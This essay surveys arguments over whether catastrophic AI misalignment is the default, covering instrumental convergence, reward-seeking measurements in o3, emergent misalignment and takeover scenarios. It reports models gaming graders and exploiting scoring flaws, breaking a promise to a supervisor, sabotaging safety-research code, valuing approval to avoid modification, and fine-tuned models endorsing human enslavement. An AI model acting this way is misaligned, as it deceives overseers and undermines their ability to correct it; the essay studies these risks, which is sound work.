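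grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where G is the grader, D is the other authority and rate_f is how often the model's output has feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The contrast matters because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might guess that users like them too.

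The gap tended to grow from the early copies of o3 to the late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late copy than in the early one.

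The method also produced sensible results on models whose dispositions the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its scoring. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for that version, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, describes reward-seeking as a "natural attractor", because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. This is nearly the training goal convergence thesis, with reward in place of power. But the result may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find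 the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking in every model, though one negative result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding.

The o3 results also don't establish that reward became a final goal. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification, and that their definition covers both. The timber example raised the same problem, but the stakes are higher here. When nobody is grading, a model that values approval for its own sake loses its reason to please the grader, while one that was protecting another objective may take the opportunity to pursue it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward on the current task is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that similar motives are at least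 about as plausible and carry different risks.

### How a trait spreads

Ngo's second route is a claim about selection, and researchers have begun to treat it with the mathematics of evolution. The Price equation, in its simplest form, gives the change in a trait's average level as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and hoards resources in four of them. Three of the hoarding attempts succeed, as do three of the six others. If training simply copied the successful attempts, hoarding would go from 40% to 50% of the total. The equation gives the same answer: the covariance is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, and dividing by the success rate of 0.6 gives an increase of 0.1.

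*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied this idea to a small artificial policy. A hidden "quality" of each action determined the reward, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait still rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both curves. So power-seeking could spread even in training where power doesn't help, if it tends to accompany something that does. The experiment also supports Ngo's point about local search, since a trait that no action displayed could not increase. But language models start reinforcement learning with many tendencies from pretraining, so this limit probably constrains them less than it would an agent that starts from nothing.

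More varied training also favors strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a general strategy can get all 1,000. With 100 environments, the trick gets at most 10 rounds and the general strategy can still get 1,000. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. The diversity required follows roughly a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

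If real training behaves like the toy model, Ngo's condition about "sufficiently rich environments" matters a great deal. Variety should favour acquiring power in the same way, if doing so increases reward in most environments. It should also favour working out what the user wants and doing it. Like these, most arguments about which traits will spread are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, proposes a formal framework for measuring the pressures involved, so that researchers can test such arguments against each other.

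### Kokotajlo's list

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tried to list all the serious possibilities for the goals of Agent-3, an imagined AI from a scenario about 2027 that he and his colleagues wrote. Its developers train it with huge amounts of reinforcement learning, and nearly all the feedback is automated, with AIs judging the tasks that have no checkable answer. Agent-3 therefore falls partly within the case that Ngo set aside.

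*What goals will AIs have?*, a version posted for comment, includes the probabilities that Kokotajlo and his collaborators Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave to each kind of goal being prominent in Agent-3's behaviour. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several kinds of goal.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
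| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, including convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Estimates for reward range from 5% to 50%, even among people who wrote the scenario together. Kokotajlo argues that any other goal will sometimes conflict with getting reward, and training will then push the AI towards caring about reward. But such conflicts may be rare, training is finite, and most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour.

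Ngo's second route falls in the fifth row, which includes the possibility that an AI acquires a drive for resources or something like curiosity. But the row also covers any other proxy, and the supporting experiment is about one of those. A small network trained to find cheese in mazes learned to head for the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been. According to the list, convergent goals are rather specific compared with the other proxies an AI could learn. So 50% to 80% is only an upper limit on how likely the three thought the second route was.

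The first route could follow from any row, since an AI with almost any of these goals might work out that power would help achieve them. One commenter thought this depends on whether the goals are about outcomes. He suggested that an AI that maximises something slightly different from wellbeing has a reason to take over, while one that tries to be "schmonest" instead of honest might be badly dysfunctional without directly causing a disaster.

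## Is catastrophe the default outcome? The defenders' replies

Calling catastrophe the default outcome means that we should expect it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it. Ngo thought the classic theses fell far short of establishing this. The longest exchange under his post was with a commenter who liked the post but defended the old arguments.

### Two popular errors

The defender began with the people Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing against. He remembered when otherwise smart people thought a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it could work out what was right or what its designers had meant. They also thought it wouldn't lie to people or take their resources unless it hated them or somebody had programmed it to kill. The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the first view, since an AI could understand morality perfectly and not care about it. The instrumental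 convergence thesis is a reply to the second, since an AI with no feelings about people could still harm them to take something it needs.

Another commenter gave a similar history, describing MIRI's five theses as basically a list of things the futurist Ray Kurzweil was wrong about. People with Kurzweil's views had pictured an AGI built with no concern for safety as something like a person from a foreign culture. According to this commenter, Yudkowsky had needed the theses himself. Yudkowsky had at first dismissed alignment research because he thought moral truths were motivating, so any AGI smart enough to learn them would act on them.

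Ngo didn't dispute the history, but he replied that there had been "too big a jump" from showing that other people were wrong to concluding that the arguments for AI risk were right. The second commenter agreed that a fair number of people had made this mistake early on.

### The loaded die and the distant planet

The defender thought the jump was reasonable for anyone who had no idea how AI would be built. In his analogy, you come across people playing a game with a crudely carved, many-sided die, which they call a "special asymmetric loaded die". At first you think something bad happens if one particular symbol comes up, but then the players tell you that it happens unless one particular symbol comes up. You should then expect a bad result, even though you know the die is loaded.

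The mathematics supports him. If the die has 20 sides and you have no idea which sides the loading favours, your probability for the safe symbol should be 1/20, however heavily it is loaded.

His second analogy was about the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody knows what its surface looks like, but we can be very confident that its map doesn't match Earth's, because Earth's is a tiny part of the space of possible maps. This holds even though planets don't get their surfaces by random draw either. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that AI will be fine by default.

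Ngo answered that someone who really was ignorant about AI would have little reason to set aside what we know from earlier technology, which is that "we build things that do what we want". The defender called this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the category that suits it. The defender said AI could equally be compared to invasive species, which displace the species already there, or to the side effects of new technology, since the dispute is over what a paperclip-making AI would do besides make paperclips.

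The die analogy works for a bystander, but AI developers load the die themselves and try to favour the symbol they want. So we can't infer how often they succeed from the bystander's 1/20 chance.

### Counting possible designs

A third commenter argued that if almost all goals lead an AGI to seek the same instrumental goals, this surely applies to trained AGIs too. Ngo replied, borrowing from Garfinkel, that almost all possible ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel. We can infer very little about real cars from this, because the process of building things selects a small part of what is possible.

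He added that Bostrom had written only of "a wide range" of goals, then corrected himself, because Bostrom does say "almost all" in the paragraph before his definition. Ngo had relied on the same reading of Bostrom when he called the defender's phrase "vast majority" misleading, so that objection fails, but the argument about cars is unaffected.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 possible AGI designs and 990 of them would be catastrophic. The training process can produce only ten of the 1,000, each with equal probability, and one of those ten is catastrophic.

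| What one knows | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only that 990 of 1,000 designs are bad | 99% |
| That training yields one of ten designs, but not which ten | 99% |
| That one of those ten is bad | 10% |

The middle row illustrates the defender's point that learning that a process is selective doesn't help until one learns what it selects, and the last row illustrates Ngo's point.

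A car manufacturer can see whether a car has a steering wheel, but AI developers mostly select on behaviour, so if all ten designs pass every test, testing can't remove the bad one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against counting arguments in a 2024 essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". Far more functions fit a network's training data but fail on new data than fit both, so if we judged by counting functions, we would expect neural networks never to generalise. But they usually generalise well. The common explanation is that training favours simple functions, which take up larger regions in the space of possible weights. A defender can respond by counting settings of the weights instead of functions, but then has to show that harmful goals take up more of that space than harmless ones, which is a claim about training.

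### The strawberry on the plate

Ngo asked for sources that justified "vast majority". The defender couldn't remember any in particular, so he reconstructed the argument. He argued that every goal people had imagined giving a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe once they spelled it out in detail, and that they had tried hard to find exceptions and failed. He inferred that the vast majority of possible goals would do the same. Thorstad finds similar reasoning in later defences of AI risk, which argue that alignment is difficult because it is hard to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

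The defender gave "Place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" as an example of a failed exception. The usual worry is about an agent that maximises the probability of success. Suppose it has put the strawberry on the plate and is 99.9% sure it did so correctly. Building a better camera to check would raise this to 99.99%, and guarding the plate against thieves would raise it further. The agent can always do something else to increase the probability, and more resources always help.

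Ngo thought this argument proved far too much. He pointed out that he was a general intelligence himself and could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. He attributed this to being "able to have bounded goals", not to sharing human values. He thought the failed attempts had shown only that nobody knew how to write the strawberry goal as a simple utility function for a superintelligent maximiser. Since nobody knew how to code a simple utility function into an AGI either, he saw no reason to treat that kind of goal as the standard one.

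The defender suggested that Ngo might instead have behaved well because he was aligned with the people around him, or because he wasn't powerful enough to do much damage. He asked Ngo to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens have trained him to be smarter and faster than they are, and they are telling him to put a berry on a plate. They have been so careless that he could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue his friends on Earth. The defender was sure that Ngo would not put the berry on the plate.

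This is a good reply to the claim that Ngo's own case proves anything about AI, but it doesn't show that bounded goals are rare or unstable. The man in the robot ignores the berry because he already has other goals, including saving his friends. The story shows that giving an agent a bounded instruction doesn't make its goals bounded. Whether a trained AI would have ambitions beyond its instructions depends on its training, and the o3 experiments suggest that at least one model came to care about what its grader wanted across many tasks.

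The defender granted that later work had made bounded designs seem "not-totally-impossible". One of his examples was the quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions an ordinary person might take, instead of always taking the very best one. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be for that person. If an ordinary action has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantiliser's has at most a one in ten million chance. The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary person's actions are, and it weakens as the agent makes more choices.

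### The charge of circularity

Ngo's last objection was that the defender's reasoning was circular. We know that unbounded, large-scale final goals lead to convergent instrumental goals, but we don't understand goals well enough to say that everything outside a "very small region" ends in disaster. Ngo argued that this claim requires assuming that goals are unbounded and concerned with consequences by default, and then concluding that other goals are hard to get.

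He saw one way to break the circle, by showing why the coherence theorems matter. These theorems say that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function can end up worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with and less money. If intelligent agents must avoid this, perhaps they all become utility maximisers. Ngo said critics had raised many objections to this use of the theorems that nobody had answered. Consistent preferences also don't seem to imply unbounded ones, since an agent can consistently prefer to stop work at five o'clock.

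The defender didn't think he was making the assumption Ngo attributed to him, but he admitted that "maybe I am" and that there was a good chance Ngo was right. He also saw a 50% chance that the classic arguments had made people too worried. Ngo said the arguments had been valuable and that people were right to become more worried because of them. But he thought they went too far, as when Yudkowsky said that the default trajectory gives approximately no chance of success.

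### Wrong, or only insufficient?

Garfinkel had a similar exchange with Sammy Martin in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Garfinkel's 80,000 Hours interview. Martin thought the classic arguments were correct in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. He said any argument for AI risk still needs the two theses, but it also needs reasons to think they apply to the way people actually build AI. He compared the classic arguments to the early stage of a science, when the ideas are still vague and lack detail, and thought the only mistake was to treat them as the whole argument.

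If the old premises were false, their failure is a reason to trust abstract reasoning about AI less in future, but if they were true but incomplete, the reasoning was quite good.

Garfinkel mostly agreed about the theses. He didn't think either was incorrect as traditionally stated, only that they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, though many presentations had treated them as if they nearly were. But he thought another part of the classic case might be mistaken. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had both expected progress to become much faster, but they disagreed about how sudden and localised the change would be. If the change isn't sudden or localised, one of the classic premises is false.

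Garfinkel was still drawn to what he called the intuitive core: if AI systems become more powerful than us and their goals differ from ours, we couldn't stop them from doing things we don't want, and subtle but important differences in goals might be hard to rule out. He wasn't sure anyone could turn this into a rigorous argument.

### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" gives the classic argument for worrying about subtle differences. It argues that a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be nearly worthless if it lacked one of them. Without boredom, for instance, a civilisation might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If this is right, a nearly aligned AI is not good enough, and catastrophe looks much more like the default.

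Ngo asked what the small error is. It could be an error in the rewards during training or a small change in the system that training produces.

Errors in the rewards are measurable in principle. Ngo suggested comparing the reward an agent gets with the reward we would give if we were fully informed about the consequences. Call these R and R*. If they never differ by more than ε, and γ is again the discount factor, then perfectly maximising R instead of R* costs at most

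2ε / (1 − γ).

The agent misjudges the total value of any plan by at most ε / (1 − γ), so it can overrate the plan it chooses by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

The bound holds only if the error is small in every situation. Suppose that in one situation, which deserves a reward of 0, the agent can fool its evaluators into giving 1 for as long as it likes. An agent that maximises R will go there and stay, and may lose nearly all of the 100. If the situation came up once in a million training episodes, the average error would look negligible. So value can survive slight errors across all situations but still be mostly lost to a large error in a rare one.

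Ngo found it harder to say what a small error in a trained system would be, because we have no good way to measure the distance between goals in a neural network. If it means a small change to the weights, he thought it unlikely that one would make a fully aligned agent cause a catastrophe. He took this to be roughly the claim that there is a "broad basin of corrigibility". A corrigible agent helps people correct it, and the hope is that a nearly corrigible agent would help them remove its remaining flaws. The basin claim is stronger than Ngo needed, since a system could remain safe after a small change to its weights without helping people repair it.

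### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result in 2025 that seems to count against Ngo's view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. So the insecure code alone wasn't responsible, and the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

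They called this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found that a very small change to the network can cause it. They produced it in a model with 14 billion weights by altering a single layer, using an update of the form W + baᵀ, where W is the layer's table of weights and a and b are lists of numbers. They also found it hard to teach a model to give bad medical advice without making it bad in general, and had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. For the same amount of change to the weights, becoming bad in general fitted the examples better than giving bad advice only about medicine.

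But fine-tuning doesn't shift weights at random. Let B(θ) be the rate at which a network with weights θ gives harmful answers. A small change δ alters B by about ∇B · δ. The effect is ‖∇B‖ ‖δ‖ if δ points in the direction that raises B fastest, and typically smaller by a factor of √n if δ points in a random direction, where n is the number of weights. For 14 billion weights, √n is about 118,000. This rough calculation holds only for small changes, but it fits the fact that companies routinely round off all of a model's weights to save memory, and the model usually behaves much as before.

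Emergent misalignment doesn't refute what Ngo wrote, especially as he was talking about a fully aligned agent and nobody would describe GPT-4o that way. But it does make his point much less comforting, because deployed systems change mostly through further training, which is always directed at something. Directed training can also repair the damage. OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour, at least as far as their tests could detect.

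An Anthropic experiment from late 2025 connects the two kinds of error. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model already trained on text about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that allowed cheating. The flaw in the rewards was narrow, but as the model learned to cheat, it also became worse on every broader measure of misalignment they used. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider effect, although the model continued to cheat. A small error in the rewards can therefore become a large error in a system's motives, and the size of that error depends partly on how the model interprets its own behaviour.

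### Both sides now argue from training

Ngo developed his own case for risk with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which first appeared in 2022. They argue that AGIs trained like today's best models could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to achieve those goals. They give three reasons to expect misaligned goals: evaluators may make consistent mistakes, a system may fixate on the feedback itself, and features of the training environment, like the green door, may happen to correlate with reward.

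The paper also addresses bounded goals. It is concerned with "broadly-scoped" goals, meaning those that apply over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations. Ngo had accused the defender of assuming that training would produce such goals, and the paper treats this as a claim that needs an argument. The latest version adds experimental findings up to early 2025. It concludes that these outcomes could happen without substantial effort to prevent them, which is still a weaker claim than that they almost certainly would.

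Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do say that, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument no longer depends mainly on the space of possible minds. They stress that engineers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and one chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their main analogy is evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food. We ended up liking sweetness, and once we had the technology, we invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect AIs to acquire similarly odd preferences, and think that hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world with people in it.

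The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that the analogy with evolution shows how training could go wrong but not that it probably will. Evolution had no foresight and wasn't trying to make us care about anything, whereas developers can choose the training data, test a system in unusual situations, look inside it and train it again. He also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment.

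Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that all of this testing happens while an AI is too weak to take over, but what matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

The strength of this reply depends on how different the first dangerous AI is from earlier ones, a question close to the premise about sudden progress that Garfinkel doubted. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers will have seen many systems similar to the dangerous one. But gradual progress doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a system could have the same goals as its predecessor and act differently once a takeover would succeed. Developers can't safely test for this by giving the system a real chance to take over.
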